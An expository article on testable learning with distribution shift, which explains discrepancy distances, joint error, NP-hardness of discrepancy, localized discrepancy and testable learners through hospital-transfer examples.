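# Testable learning with distribution shift: certifying a test set before trusting predictions on it

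## When can a classifier be trusted on data it was not trained on?

People often use a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into two groups, on data from a different source than the data it learned from. *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2024) introduced a theoretical framework for this situation, called testable learning with distribution shift, or TDS learning. A TDS learning algorithm first examines the new, unlabeled data, then either supplies a classifier with a proven bound on its error on that data or refuses to supply one.

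The standard example involves two hospitals. In Stavropoulos's 2025 poster, *Efficiently Certifiable Guarantees for Learning with Distribution Shift*, hospital A has patients' records and treatment outcomes, but hospital B has only records. Doctors at B have to decide on treatments, and their only evidence about what works comes from A. Suppose A has trained a classifier that reads a record and outputs +1 (treat) or −1 (do not treat). Should B use it? In *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift*, Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues raise the same question about a self-driving car that has to drive in the suburbs using a model that learned the risk of collision in a big city.

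### What validation settles

If B's patients came from the same source as A's, A's statisticians could estimate the classifier's error on B's patients using only A's data. They would hold back some labeled patients, train on the rest, and count the classifier's mistakes on the held-back patients. Since nobody used those patients in training, each one is an independent trial of the classifier, and the share of mistakes among them is an unbiased estimate of the true error. Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far an average of independent trials strays from its expected value, gives the sample size. With m held-back patients, the observed share lies within γ of the true error with probability at least 1 − 2·exp(−2mγ²). For a margin of three percentage points and 95% confidence, about 2,050 patients are enough, regardless of how long the records are, how complicated the classifier is, or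 whether the assumptions behind the training method were true.

Ben-David (2012) points out in *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation* that most guarantees in statistical learning assume that one fixed probability distribution generates both the training and the test examples. Once B's patients differ from A's, the held-back sample still measures the error at A precisely, but by itself it gives no information about the error at B. Repeating the measurement at B would require a couple of thousand treatment outcomes from B, which B doesn't have.

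The gap can be large. *External validation of predictive models for diagnosis, management and severity* (Marcinkevičs, Sokol and colleagues, 2025) took models for appendicitis in children built on 430 patients in Regensburg and tested them on 301 patients in Düsseldorf. It measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). For the best-balanced model, AUROC fell from 0.96 to 0.85 on diagnosis and from 0.90 to 0.75 on severity. Retraining with most of the Düsseldorf patients included raised the diagnosis score only to 0.87, a gain well within the statistical noise. Drops on outside patients seem to be normal. In *Artificial intelligence models for predicting acute kidney injury*, a 2025 systematic review, AUROC often fell by nearly 0.05 to 0.1, and more than two-thirds of the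 reviewed studies had not tested their models on outside patients.

But a model sometimes works well at a new hospital. *Identification of Patients With Congestive Heart Failure From the Electronic Health Records* describes models trained at each of two Boston hospitals and tested at the other. One did about as well as in ordinary validation, and the other did significantly worse. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, which used data from 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals, reports significant changes in the data, detected without any labels. Only some of those changes were harmful. The study's first author, in Healthcare in Europe's *Strategies to prevent AI model data shifts in hospitals*, reports harmful shifts when models moved from community hospitals to academic ones and none the other way. So B cannot tell just from a difference between two sets of records whether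 the classifier will fail there. The German and Boston researchers could measure success or failure because they had labels from the second hospital.

### The vocabulary of the problem

An example is a pair (x, y), where x is a list of d numbers from a patient's record (age, temperature, white cell count) and y is the label, +1 or −1. A *distribution* gives the probability of each possible example. The patients hospital A admits, for instance, follow one distribution. The labeled examples come from the *training distribution*, and the patients who still need predictions come from the *test distribution*. Much of the older literature calls these distributions the *source* and the *target*, and calls the whole problem *domain adaptation*.

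The *marginal* is the distribution of x without the label. B's records without outcomes are a sample from the test marginal. The median age was 11.5 years in Regensburg and 10.1 in Düsseldorf, so the two marginals differ.

*Covariate shift* means that the marginal distribution of the inputs changes while the rule that assigns labels stays the same. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) describes a user who trains a spam filter on a work mailbox and installs it at home. If the user's idea of spam is the same in both places, only the mix of mail has changed, but the filter may well throw out personal emails because its training data contained hardly any.

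Labels from A give no information about records unlike any at A unless we assume something about the labeling rule. We state that assumption as a *concept class*, a set of functions that is supposed to contain the true rule or that we compare the learner against. For example, the rules that treat all patients above some age form a concept class, with one member for each cutoff.

The most important class in TDS learning is the class of *halfspaces*. A halfspace multiplies each number in a record by a weight, adds the results and compares the total with a threshold τ; in symbols, f(x) = sign(w·x − τ). An example is a clinical score that adds points for symptoms and recommends surgery above a certain total. The points where the total equals τ form a hyperplane, a flat boundary that divides the space of records in two, and a record's label depends on which side it is on. A halfspace is homogeneous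 if τ = 0, which means the boundary passes through the origin; general halfspaces allow any τ.

The standard account of learning from a single source is *PAC learning* ("probably approximately correct"), which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. A PAC learner for a class receives labeled examples and, with probability at least 1 − δ, outputs a classifier with error at most ε. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, at least 99 runs in 100 should produce a classifier that is wrong on at most one patient in twenty.

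That definition assumes the *realizable* setting, in which some function in the class makes no errors. Under distribution shift, this means that one function labels both distributions correctly, such as a point score that is correct for every patient at both hospitals. In the *agnostic* setting, there may be no such function. When all the data come from one source, the learner's error should then be within ε of the lowest error achievable in the class, which *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (2026) defines as the optimal error. If the best point score misjudges 8% of patients, an agnostic learner with ε = 0.02 must misjudge at most 10%.

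Many efficient algorithms also assume that the marginal has a particular form, such as standard Gaussian or log-concave. Under the *standard Gaussian* distribution, the d coordinates are independent and each follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, so the distribution looks the same from every direction. Measurement errors rescaled to a common unit are the textbook example. *Log-concave* distributions are a wider family whose densities have a concave logarithm, which gives them one peak and tails that fall off at least exponentially. The family includes the uniform distribution on a cube but excludes populations that form two separate clumps, such as newborns and pensioners. Hospital records are not Gaussian, since they are full of yes-or-no entries and missing values. TDS learning makes the assumption only about the training marginal and assumes nothing about the test marginal.

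The last item is *running time*. Theorists express it as a function of the dimension d and the permitted error ε, and they care about how it grows. The table below uses records with d = 100 entries and natural logarithms, and it omits all constants, so its numbers show orders of growth and do not predict any program's running time.

| Growth | Steps at ε = 0.1 | Steps at ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| d/ε (polynomial) | 1,000 | 2,000 |
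| d^(log 1/ε) (quasi-polynomial) | about 40,000 | about 980,000 |
| d^(1/ε²) | 10^200 | 10^800 |

Changing the setting can move a problem from the top of this table to the bottom. Stavropoulos notes that with Gaussian inputs and no shift, a PAC learner for halfspaces runs in polynomial time. For agnostic learning of the same class, Klivans and colleagues cite evidence that the running time must grow roughly as shown in the last row. The known algorithms listed in *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* run in about that time.

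### The joint error

One more quantity decides whether A's labels are of any use to B. For each function in the class, add its error on the training distribution to its error on the test distribution. The smallest such sum is the *joint error*, written λ:

λ = min over f in C of [ err(f; training) + err(f; test) ].

In the realizable setting, λ is 0. When λ is small, some function in the class has low error at both hospitals, and a learner may be able to find that function, or one close to it, from A's labels.

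Covariate shift does not guarantee that λ is small. Suppose a treatment helps only patients between 30 and 70, at both hospitals. A's patients are spread evenly over the ages 20 to 50, and B's over 50 to 80. The class consists of rules with a single age cutoff, in either direction. The rule "treat from 30 up" makes no errors at A but is wrong for the third of B's patients who are over 70. The rule "treat below 70" makes no errors at B but is wrong for the third of A's patients who are under 30. No rule in the class has a smaller total error across the two hospitals, so λ = 1/3, and A's data contain no evidence of an upper age limit.

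When λ is large, the problem can be impossible to solve. Suppose B's patients have exactly the same marginal as A's, and consider two possible worlds. In the first, B's labels follow the same rule as A's; in the second, every label at B is the opposite of what A's rule would give. A learner sees A's labeled patients and B's unlabeled records, which are identical in the two worlds. If its classifier is wrong on 3 of B's next 100 patients in the first world, it is wrong on 97 of them in the second, so it errs on at least half in one of the worlds. Allowing the learner to refuse does not help, because if it refuses in the second world, it must refuse just as often in the first, where A's classifier was fine. The joint error is 0 in the first world if A's rule belongs to the class, but 1 in the second, since every classifier is wrong about each kind of patient at exactly one of the two hospitals.

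Assuming covariate shift rules out the second world, where a treatment that works in one town does the reverse in the next, but it does not remove the difficulty. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben David, Lu and colleagues, 2010) proved that the difficulty remains even if the marginals are also similar as far as the class can tell. In the version that Redko and colleagues give, one can choose the two marginals so that every learner without test labels has some labeling rule, shared by both distributions, on which its test error is at least 1/2 with probability at least 1/2. For example, suppose ages are recorded in days, A's patients all have even ages and B's all have odd ages, and the treatment helps only patients with even ages. The same rule labels both populations and no age cutoff can tell them apart, yet every label at A is +1 and every label at B is −1. This example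 is silly, and Klivans and colleagues likewise call their own flipped-label construction contrived, but unlabeled data cannot rule out such a case.

In real hospitals, the labeling rule can depend partly on local custom. Marcinkevičs and colleagues predict surgery, and their label is whether the surgeons operated, which they did on 38.4% of the patients in Regensburg and 80.5% in Düsseldorf. If the two hospitals had admitted identical mixes of patients, any fixed classifier would have recommended surgery equally often at both. Its error rates at the two hospitals would then have added up to at least 42 percentage points, so λ would have been at least 0.42. But signs of peritonitis, an inflammation of the lining of the abdomen, appeared in 38.4% of the children in Regensburg and 64.1% in Düsseldorf, so part of the gap in surgery rates surely reflects sicker patients. We can't tell from these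 rates how large that part is.

Measuring λ requires labels from the test distribution, so B cannot compute it and has to assume it is small. Klivans and colleagues make this assumption explicitly, and they show that no TDS learner can guarantee an error below the order of λ.

If λ is small, the doctors at B have three options. They can assume that the two marginals are close, by a measure such as the discrepancy distance, and use A's error rate with a correction. They can estimate the classifier's accuracy from B's unlabeled records, for instance from how confident its outputs are there, but this estimate has no proven guarantee. Or they can run a test on those records that either certifies low error or does not certify the classifier, in which case they can collect some outcomes of their own.

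## Why not measure the distance between the training and test data?

The doctors at B have unlabeled records from both hospitals. They could measure the distance between the two sets of records and add it to A's error rate. This would bound the error at B without their having to accept or refuse B's records. Whether this works depends on the distance they choose.

### Total variation distance

The *total variation distance* between two distributions is the largest gap between the probabilities they give to any single event:

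TV(D, D′) = max over events E of | P_D[E] − P_D′[E] |.

The total variation (TV) distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that have no records in common. If the same rule assigns labels at hospital A, which supplies the training data, and hospital B, which supplies the test data, the records that the classifier gets wrong form one such event. Its error at B can therefore exceed its error at A by at most the TV distance. An error of 4% at A and a distance of 0.03 would guarantee an error of at most 7% at B.

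In *A theory of learning from different domains* (2009), Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues raise two objections to this distance. One is that nobody can estimate it accurately from finite samples of arbitrary distributions. Suppose a record has 100 yes-or-no entries, so 2^100 (about 10^30) different records are possible. A's patients are spread evenly over all of them and B's over a random half, so TV is 1/2. In a sample of a billion records from B, the chance that any record occurs twice is about one in a trillion, and a sample without repeats looks like one from A. Repeats become common only at around 2^50 records, or 10^15. Klivans and colleagues likewise note that testing whether two distributions are close requires a number of samples that grows exponentially with the dimension, even in simple cases.

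The other objection is that total variation counts changes that make no difference to the classifier. In the earlier hospital example, ages are in days, and A has only even ages while B has only odd ones, so their total variation distance is 1, the maximum. But if the right treatment depends only on whether a patient is above a certain age, an age cutoff that works at A also works at B.

### Distances that depend on the concept class

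Both objections lose their force if the maximum runs over fewer events. In 2006, Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, in *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation*, applied such a restricted distance to this problem. For a chosen collection 𝒜 of sets of records, the *d_A distance* is

d_A(D, D′) = max over sets a in 𝒜 of | P_D[a] − P_D′[a] |.

(Their version has an extra factor of 2.) The sets that matter are those on which a classifier could be wrong, meaning those where it could disagree with the unknown true rule. If the classifier and the true rule both belong to the concept class C, each such set is the disagreement region of two functions in C. So 𝒜 should contain the disagreement regions of all pairs of functions in C.

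Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2009), in *Domain Adaptation*, built this choice into the definition of the *discrepancy distance*:

disc(D, D′) = max over f₁, f₂ in C of | P_D[f₁ ≠ f₂] − P_D′[f₁ ≠ f₂] |.

Their definition also covers other ways of scoring a prediction, such as squared error when the output is a number. For classification, it is the same as the d_A distance over disagreement regions. It can be 0 for two different distributions, so it is not strictly a distance, but this is an advantage here. Two age cutoffs disagree either on a range of ages or on everything outside a range. Even and odd ages fill any range almost equally, so the discrepancy between the two hospitals is close to 0.

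### The bound on test error

For every classifier h in C, Ben-David and colleagues' 2009 bound, written with the discrepancy distance, is

err(h; test) ≤ err(h; training) + disc(training, test) + λ.

The proof uses only the triangle inequality. Let f* be the function in C that achieves the joint error λ.

1. If h mislabels a record, then either h disagrees with f* there or f* mislabels it too. Hence err(h; test) ≤ P_test[h ≠ f*] + err(f*; test).
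2. Both h and f* belong to C, so the definition of discrepancy gives P_test[h ≠ f*] ≤ P_training[h ≠ f*] + disc.
3. If h and f* disagree on a record, one of them is wrong about it. Hence P_training[h ≠ f*] ≤ err(h; training) + err(f*; training).

Substituting the third line into the second and the second into the first gives the bound, since the two errors of f* add up to λ. If the error at A is 4%, the discrepancy is 0.07 and λ = 0.02, the error at B is at most 4% + 7% + 2% = 13%.

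The proof doesn't require the labeling rule to stay the same. If the rule changes, λ grows. λ also accounts for the risk from differences between the hospitals that the discrepancy ignores. If the treatment works only for patients with even ages, the discrepancy for age cutoffs is still close to 0, but λ is about 1, so the bound allows an error of 100% at B.

Mansour and colleagues proved a second bound, which keeps the discrepancy but changes the other two terms. It replaces the classifier's training error with the share of A's patients on whom the classifier disagrees with the best function for A. It replaces λ with the error at B of the best function for B, plus the share of A's patients on whom these two best functions disagree. This bound can be much tighter. Suppose the discrepancy is 0 and the classifier is a point score that is the best one at both hospitals and errs on 10% of patients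 at each. The first bound gives 10% + 20% = 30%, while the second gives 10%, which is the classifier's true error at B. Neither bound is always better, and both contain terms that B cannot measure without labels.

### Two wedges in the plane

In the realizable setting λ is 0, so the discrepancy alone limits how much worse a classifier can do at B. An example in the plane shows how large the discrepancy can be, even for a very simple class.

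Suppose two homogeneous halfspaces have normals, the arrows perpendicular to their boundaries, that are 18 degrees apart. Their boundaries are lines through the origin that cross at 18 degrees, and the halfspaces disagree in the two opposite wedges between the lines. The wedges cover 36 of the 360 degrees, so a rotationally symmetric training distribution, such as the standard Gaussian, puts 10% of its probability there. If the test distribution lies entirely inside the wedges, the halfspaces disagree on all of it, and the discrepancy is at least 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. If one halfspace is the true rule and the other is the learner's output, the error rises from 10% in training to 100% on the test data.

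The example also shows why the sets in 𝒜 have to be disagreement regions. The bound in the 2006 paper used the distance over the sets that the classifiers label positive, which here are the halfspaces themselves. If the test distribution is symmetric about the origin, every homogeneous halfspace contains exactly half of both the training and test distributions, so that distance is 0. Taken literally, the 2006 bound would then guarantee a test error of at most 10% when the true error is 100%. The 2009 version avoids this problem by using disagreement regions.

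### Few enough samples, too many pairs

Unlike total variation, the discrepancy of halfspaces can be estimated from a reasonable number of unlabeled records. Halfspaces can split a finite set of points in only a limited number of ways, so the fraction of a large sample that falls in each disagreement region is likely to be close to the true fraction. For records with 100 entries, the formula in Ben-David and colleagues' 2009 theorem requires about 5 million records from each hospital to ensure, with 95% confidence, that the true discrepancy is at most ten percentage points above its estimate. The formula's constants are probably pessimistic. Doubling the number of entries roughly doubles this requirement, whereas it raises the 10^15 records in the total variation example to 10^30.

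With enough records and unlimited computing time, B could already have a certificate. It would estimate the discrepancy, refuse if the estimate is large, and otherwise use the function in C with the lowest error at A. That function's training error is at most λ, because f* has error at most λ on A's patients. Klivans and colleagues note that the resulting TDS learner has error 2λ + ε.

The discrepancy can take too long to compute. For a single number such as age, a computer can sort all the records and find the worst range in one pass. For halfspaces in d dimensions, Mansour and colleagues describe a method that lists every way a halfspace can label the m + n sample points, which takes time of order (m + n)^(2d). With 1,000 records from each hospital and d = 100, that is about 10^660 steps. Klivans and colleagues report that all known algorithms for computing the discrepancy take exponential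 time, even for halfspaces and decision trees.

A substitute that takes less computation is to label A's records 0 and B's records 1, then train a classifier to tell them apart. The better it does, the further apart the two hospitals' records are. In 2006 Ben-David and colleagues tried this with a program trained to tag parts of speech in the *Wall Street Journal* and tested on biomedical abstracts. On their scale, where 2 is the maximum, the distance with the original word features was 1.80, and the tagger's error on the abstracts was 25%. A random projection of the features reduced the distance to 0.22, but it also made the training data much harder to fit, and the test error rose to 56%. A third representation, which described words by how they occurred alongside features common to both kinds of text, had a distance of 0.21, fitted the training data fairly well and gave a test error of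 22%. These are only three data points, but they fit the theory that a small distance is of little use if the training error is large.

Distance estimates from a trained classifier do not amount to a certificate, as the 2006 paper acknowledges, because a certificate needs an upper limit on the distance. A classifier that separates the two sets of records well shows that they are far apart, but one that separates them badly may have missed a better separation. Methods that estimate a neural network's error by searching for another network that strongly disagrees with it have the same problem.

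### How hard is the discrepancy to compute?

The 2006 paper pointed out that even approximating the error of the best separating hyperplane is NP-hard for arbitrary data. A polynomial-time algorithm for an NP-hard problem would give polynomial-time algorithms for thousands of famously difficult problems, and few computer scientists think such algorithms exist. Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Discrepancy Testing for Learning with Distribution Shift*, proved what they describe as the first hardness result for the discrepancy distance itself.

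Their theorem concerns *polynomial threshold functions* of degree k, which label a point by the sign of a polynomial of degree at most k. For k = 1 these are the general halfspaces. For any fixed k and constant ε > 0, given two finite sets of points S and S′, it is NP-hard to tell whether the discrepancy between the uniform distributions on S and S′ is at least 1 − ε or at most ε. Even a rough estimate of the discrepancy is therefore hard to compute.

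The proof starts from an older result about learning with noise. Given points labeled +1 and −1, it is NP-hard to tell whether some halfspace labels nearly all of them correctly or no polynomial threshold function of degree 2k does noticeably better than a coin toss. The proof puts the positive points in S and the negative points in S′. If a good halfspace exists, it disagrees with the function that labels everything −1 on nearly all of S and almost none of S′, so the discrepancy is close to 1. If two polynomial threshold functions of degree k disagree noticeably more often on one set than on the other, their product, which is +1 where they agree and −1 where they disagree, can be used to tell the sets apart. The product or its negative is a polynomial threshold function of degree 2k that separates the two sets better than a coin toss. If no such function exists, the discrepancy must be close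 to 0. A fast algorithm for the discrepancy would therefore solve the noisy learning problem.

The theorem does not cover B's case. It is about worst-case pairs of distributions, and its proof chooses both. In TDS learning the test distribution can still be anything, but the training marginal is a known, well-behaved distribution such as the Gaussian. B's task is also easier than the one in the theorem. A test that supports a certificate must reject large discrepancies with high probability, but it may also reject some pairs whose discrepancy is small, as long as it accepts when the marginals are equal. B also needs to consider only those pairs of functions in C where one is the classifier that A has already trained.

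### Localized discrepancy

Chandrasekaran and colleagues turn this last observation into a definition. A *neighborhood function* N assigns to each possible output f̂ of the learner a set N(f̂) of functions in C. The *localized discrepancy* from the training to the test distribution is

disc_{f̂,N} = max over f in N(f̂) of ( P_test[f̂ ≠ f] − P_training[f̂ ≠ f] ).

Here f̂ is fixed and f varies within the neighborhood. There are also no absolute value bars, because it does no harm if two functions disagree less often at B than at A.

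Suppose the learner comes with a proof that the true rule f* lies in N(f̂), and a test accepts only if the localized discrepancy is at most ε. If the test accepts, then in the realizable setting the test error P_test[f̂ ≠ f*] is at most the training error P_training[f̂ ≠ f*] plus ε. B gets this certificate by checking only pairs of functions that include f̂. In the agnostic setting, the triangle inequality adds λ to this bound, as before.

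The gain can be large. In the wedge example, if the test distribution is spread evenly across the wedges' angles and the learner outputs a halfspace f̂ with 1% training error, the true normal is 1.8 degrees from the learned one, because the training distribution is rotationally symmetric. The global discrepancy is still 0.9, so the older bound on test error is 91%. If the neighborhood is instead all halfspaces within 1.8 degrees of f̂, each disagrees with f̂ on at most a tenth of the test distribution, because each wedge is 18 degrees wide. The localized discrepancy is then at most 0.09, and the certified error is at most 10%. If the boundary of f̂ lies more than 1.8 degrees outside the wedges, the localized discrepancy is 0 and the certified error is 1%.

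Localizing is older than TDS learning. Zhang, Long and colleagues defined a version in 2020 to reduce the number of samples needed. *Best-Effort Adaptation* (2023) objected that nobody could estimate such local quantities in standard domain adaptation, so bounds based on them would be of no use to an algorithm. The 2024 definition answers at least part of this objection, because the tester knows f̂ and a theorem about the learner shows, without data from B, that f* is in the neighborhood.

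But fixing f̂ does not by itself avoid the hardness result. The first half of that proof already fixes one of the two functions to label everything −1. The same argument therefore shows that computing the localized discrepancy is NP-hard when the neighborhood is all of C and both distributions are arbitrary. An efficient test has to exploit a well-behaved training marginal, a smaller neighborhood, or both.

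The choice of N(f̂) involves a tradeoff between how much the test must check and how close f̂ must be to f*. If N(f̂) is all of C, it automatically contains f*, but the test has to account for every function in the class. Chandrasekaran and colleagues do this for some classes by comparing averages of f̂ multiplied by products of coordinates, though the resources required can grow steeply with the required accuracy. If N(f̂) contains only functions close to f̂, the test can be much simpler, such as a count of the test points near the boundary of f̂, but the learner must first find an f̂ close enough to f*.

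Convex sets that depend on only k of the d directions in the data fall in between. If the training data is Gaussian and neither the set nor its complement is too small, the learner can approximately recover the k relevant directions. The neighborhood then contains only sets with nearly the same relevant directions. The test divides the k-dimensional space into a grid, checks that no cell holds too many test points, and checks separately for points far from the origin. Training takes time poly(d)·2^poly(k/ε), and testing takes poly(d)·(k/ε)^O(k). Training is the slower step, but Hospital A does it only once.

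## What does a learner promise if it may refuse to predict?

The idea of a learner that can refuse to predict comes from a problem without distribution shift. Suppose hospital A wants a classifier for its own future patients, and no point score is right for all of them. An agnostic learning algorithm for halfspaces should output a classifier whose error is within ε of the best point score's. But the fast algorithms are proven to do this only when the inputs follow a particular distribution, such as the standard Gaussian. On other inputs they still output a classifier, which may be much worse than the best point score, and the hospital gets no warning.

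A could try to check the assumption first, but the obstacle that makes total variation distance hard to estimate for yes-or-no records is even worse for a bell curve. Gollakota, Klivans and Kothari (2022), in *A Moment-Matching Approach to Testable Learning*, explain that no finite sample can establish that even a single measurement is Gaussian. Suppose a distribution picks at random from a finite set of about m² points that were themselves drawn from a bell curve. It is at total variation distance 1 from that curve, yet a sample of m picks probably contains no repeats and then looks exactly like m draws from the curve. A user who is not certain of the assumption therefore has to fall back on much less efficient methods that work for every distribution, as Chen, Ferreira Pinto and colleagues (2026) describe in *Testable Testing*.

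But A doesn't need Gaussian records. It needs a classifier that is nearly as good as the best halfspace, and Rubinfeld and Vasilyan (2022), in *Testing distributional assumptions of learning algorithms*, built a definition on that difference. The framework now goes by the name *testable learning*. Write opt for the lowest error that any function in the class achieves on A's patients. The algorithm receives labeled examples from an arbitrary distribution and either rejects them or accepts and outputs a classifier. In the form that later papers use, it has to meet two conditions:

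- *Soundness*: for every distribution, the probability that the algorithm accepts and outputs a classifier with error above opt + ε is at most δ.
- *Completeness*: if the inputs follow the assumed distribution, the algorithm accepts with probability at least 1 − δ, whatever the labels are.

Either condition is trivial by itself. An algorithm that always rejects is sound, and one that always accepts is complete.

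### Why fresh labels are not enough

If the labels contain no noise, so that opt = 0, A can meet both conditions with ordinary validation. It trains the classifier, counts its mistakes on held-back patients, and accepts if the error is at most about ε. A accepts whenever the assumption holds, because the learner then finds a good classifier. If A accepts, the error is small no matter what the inputs looked like.

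With noise this breaks down, because validation measures the classifier's error but not opt. Rubinfeld and Vasilyan give the example of a learner that runs with ε = 0.01 and errs on about 25% of fresh data. If some halfspace makes almost no mistakes and the learner missed it because the inputs were not Gaussian, the algorithm must reject. If the inputs are Gaussian and every halfspace errs on at least 24% of them, the algorithm must accept. The validation error is about 25% in both cases, so the algorithm needs other information to decide whether to accept.

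### Testing moments

Rubinfeld and Vasilyan's tester checks the *moments* of the inputs. A moment is the average of a product of coordinates, and its degree is the number of factors, counted with repetition. Under the standard Gaussian, the average of x₁x₂ is 0, the average of x₁² is 1 and the average of x₁⁴ is 3. A yes-or-no entry coded as +1 or −1, with both values equally common, matches the Gaussian moments up to degree 3. Its fourth moment is 1 instead of 3, so a test of degree 4 detects the difference. The tester discards records with extreme entries (and rejects if there are too many of them), computes every moment up to some degree, and accepts if all are close to their Gaussian values.

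Passing this test proves that, along every direction in the space of records, few records lie far out and few crowd into a narrow band. It does not prove that the inputs are Gaussian, but the learner needs little more than these two properties. The learner fits a polynomial to the labels, which cannot jump at the boundary of a halfspace as the labels do. This mismatch adds little error if few records lie near the boundary.

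The running time is d to a power of about 1/ε⁴. At ε = 0.1, the tester's formula gives a degree of roughly 281,000, which makes the algorithm impractical. Gollakota and colleagues lowered the exponent to about 1/ε² using sandwiching polynomials, a pair of polynomials that bound a function from above and below. This matches the best known algorithms for agnostic learning of halfspaces under the Gaussian assumption, so the test adds essentially nothing to the growth of the running time. Their method also handles any function of a constant number of halfspaces, but it requires the moments of the assumed distribution in advance.

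Testing is not always this fast. For fixed ε, an agnostic learner can handle convex sets under the Gaussian distribution in time 2 to a power of about √d. Rubinfeld and Vasilyan proved that every tester-learner for these sets needs time 2^Ω(d), where the exponent grows at least in proportion to d. The same gap appears for monotone functions of d yes-or-no entries, whose value never falls when a "no" becomes a "yes". So no general method can turn any agnostic learner into a tester-learner with little extra running time. Chen and colleagues report something similar for a different task, deciding whether a given function is monotone or far from it. With uniform inputs, about √d evaluations of the function are enough. An algorithm that may abstain but must never be misled by non-uniform inputs needs at least about 2^(d^(1/4)) evaluations.

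### How many examples the test needs

Gollakota and colleagues also found that the number of examples testable learning requires depends on the *Rademacher complexity* of the class, a standard measure of how well a class can fit pure noise. To define it, we label each of m random inputs with a coin toss and find the function in the class whose predictions agree, or disagree, most with the tosses. The function's score is the gap between its share of agreements and its share of disagreements, and the complexity is the average score. On 100 inputs, the complexity is about 0.08 for a class with a single function, which can match the tosses only by luck, and 1 for a class that can reproduce every possible labeling.

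If the complexity is at most ε/5 for m inputs, m examples plus a number of order 1/ε² are enough for testable learning. If it is still at least 5ε for some larger number M of inputs, every testable learner needs on the order of √M examples. The two bounds leave a quadratic gap. The square root comes from the same effect as in the bell-curve example. With far fewer than √M samples, a learner cannot tell the Gaussian from a distribution on M points drawn from it. A class that can fit noise on those points can label them in ways that no learner could predict from a small share of them.

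Ordinary agnostic learning does not require a small Rademacher complexity, though one is sufficient. Convex sets, for instance, need fewer examples than their complexity suggests. For halfspaces the complexity falls roughly as √(d/m), so on the order of d/ε² examples would be enough if computing time were unlimited. The exponent 1/ε² comes from the fastest known algorithm.

### Promising less, or rejecting more

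That running time is still absurd (the 10^200 steps of the earlier table). Testable learning is at least as hard as agnostic learning, so the evidence that agnostic learning cannot be much faster applies to it too. One way to get a faster algorithm is to accept a weaker error guarantee. For well-behaved inputs, polynomial-time algorithms already existed with error at most C·opt + ε, usually written O(opt) + ε, where C is a constant that does not depend on d. *An Efficient Tester-Learner for Halfspaces* (2023) and *Efficient Testable Learning of Halfspaces with Adversarial Label Noise* (2023) extended this guarantee to testable learning of homogeneous halfspaces. The guarantee is useful only when opt is small. With C = 5, the bound is 5% + ε if the best score errs on 1% of patients, but 100% if it errs on 20%.

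The other option is to keep the promise of opt + ε and reject more often. Under *Massart noise*, each label is wrong with a probability that may differ from patient to patient but never exceeds some η below 1/2, such as 0.3. Diakonikolas, Iakovidis and colleagues (2026), in *Testable Learning of General Halfspaces under Massart Noise*, credit Goel and colleagues with extending the completeness condition to cover the labels too. The algorithm must then accept if the inputs are Gaussian and the labels come from a halfspace with Massart noise, but it may reject in any other case. Soundness still applies to every distribution. For homogeneous halfspaces, Goel and colleagues obtained error opt + ε in polynomial time, as long as η stays a fixed distance below 1/2.

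Diakonikolas and colleagues extended this to general halfspaces, with a running time of d raised to a polynomial in log(1/ε). Statistical query algorithms, which use the data only through approximate averages, need an exponent of order log(1/ε) even without any test, so this running time is probably close to the best possible.

The test starts from a halfspace h that an older learning algorithm produces. If h is the true rule and η = 0.3, then in any region, including the one where h disagrees with another halfspace f, the labels should agree with h at least 40 percentage points more often than they disagree with it. The error of f minus the error of h is the probability that a point falls in that region of disagreement and its label matches h, minus the probability that it falls there and its label matches f. So if the labels there match h more often than f, f cannot be the better classifier,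 even if the noise was never of the Massart kind. Checking every f would take too long, so the test cuts the space into thin slabs parallel to the boundary of h, checks in each slab that the inputs look Gaussian, and replaces the regions of disagreement with low-degree polynomials.

### Back to distances between distributions

Testable learning is closely tied to the distances between distributions that domain adaptation uses. *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* studies how to decide whether an unknown distribution P equals a reference distribution, or whether some function in a class has averages under the two that differ by more than ε. The largest such difference is the d_A distance. A testable learner for the class can be turned into an efficient test of this kind by a short construction.

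Suppose we mix samples from P, labeled 1, with equally many samples from the reference distribution, labeled 0. If the two distributions are equal, the labels are random, every classifier has error 1/2, and the learner must accept because the mixture has the assumed marginal. If some function in the class instead averages more than ε higher under P than under the reference distribution, it predicts the labels with error below 1/2 − ε/2. The learner must then either reject or output a classifier that is almost as good, whose error rate on fresh samples reveals the difference. (If the function's average is lower under P, swapping the labels gives the same result.) A testable learner can therefore certify that two distributions are close, which an ordinary classifier trained to tell them apart cannot do.

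The paper's result in the other direction is weaker, because the testable learner obtained from a test of this kind also needs membership queries, which give it the label of any point it chooses.

### The definition of TDS learning

Everything so far certifies A's classifier for A's own patients. Klivans and colleagues kept the option to reject but applied the test to the inputs from B. Their definition fixes a concept class C, a training marginal D, the numbers ε and δ, and a function ψ that describes how the error bound may depend on the joint error λ. The algorithm receives labeled examples from the training distribution and unlabeled examples from the test distribution. It either rejects or accepts and outputs a classifier h. It is a TDS learner if the following holds for every training distribution with marginal D and every test distribution:

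- *Soundness*: with probability at least 1 − δ over the samples, either the algorithm rejects or err(h; test) ≤ ψ(λ) + ε.
- *Completeness*: if the test marginal equals D, the algorithm accepts with probability at least 1 − δ.

In the realizable setting, the two conditions must hold only when λ = 0, and the certified error is ε. In the agnostic setting, ψ(λ) is typically a constant times λ.

The test marginal can be anything, so B may be a maternity ward or a nursing home. The training marginal must be D, but the basic definition does not require the algorithm to check this. For homogeneous halfspaces, Klivans and colleagues point out that one could also test this assumption by first running a tester-learner on A's data, but they leave the formal statement to later work.

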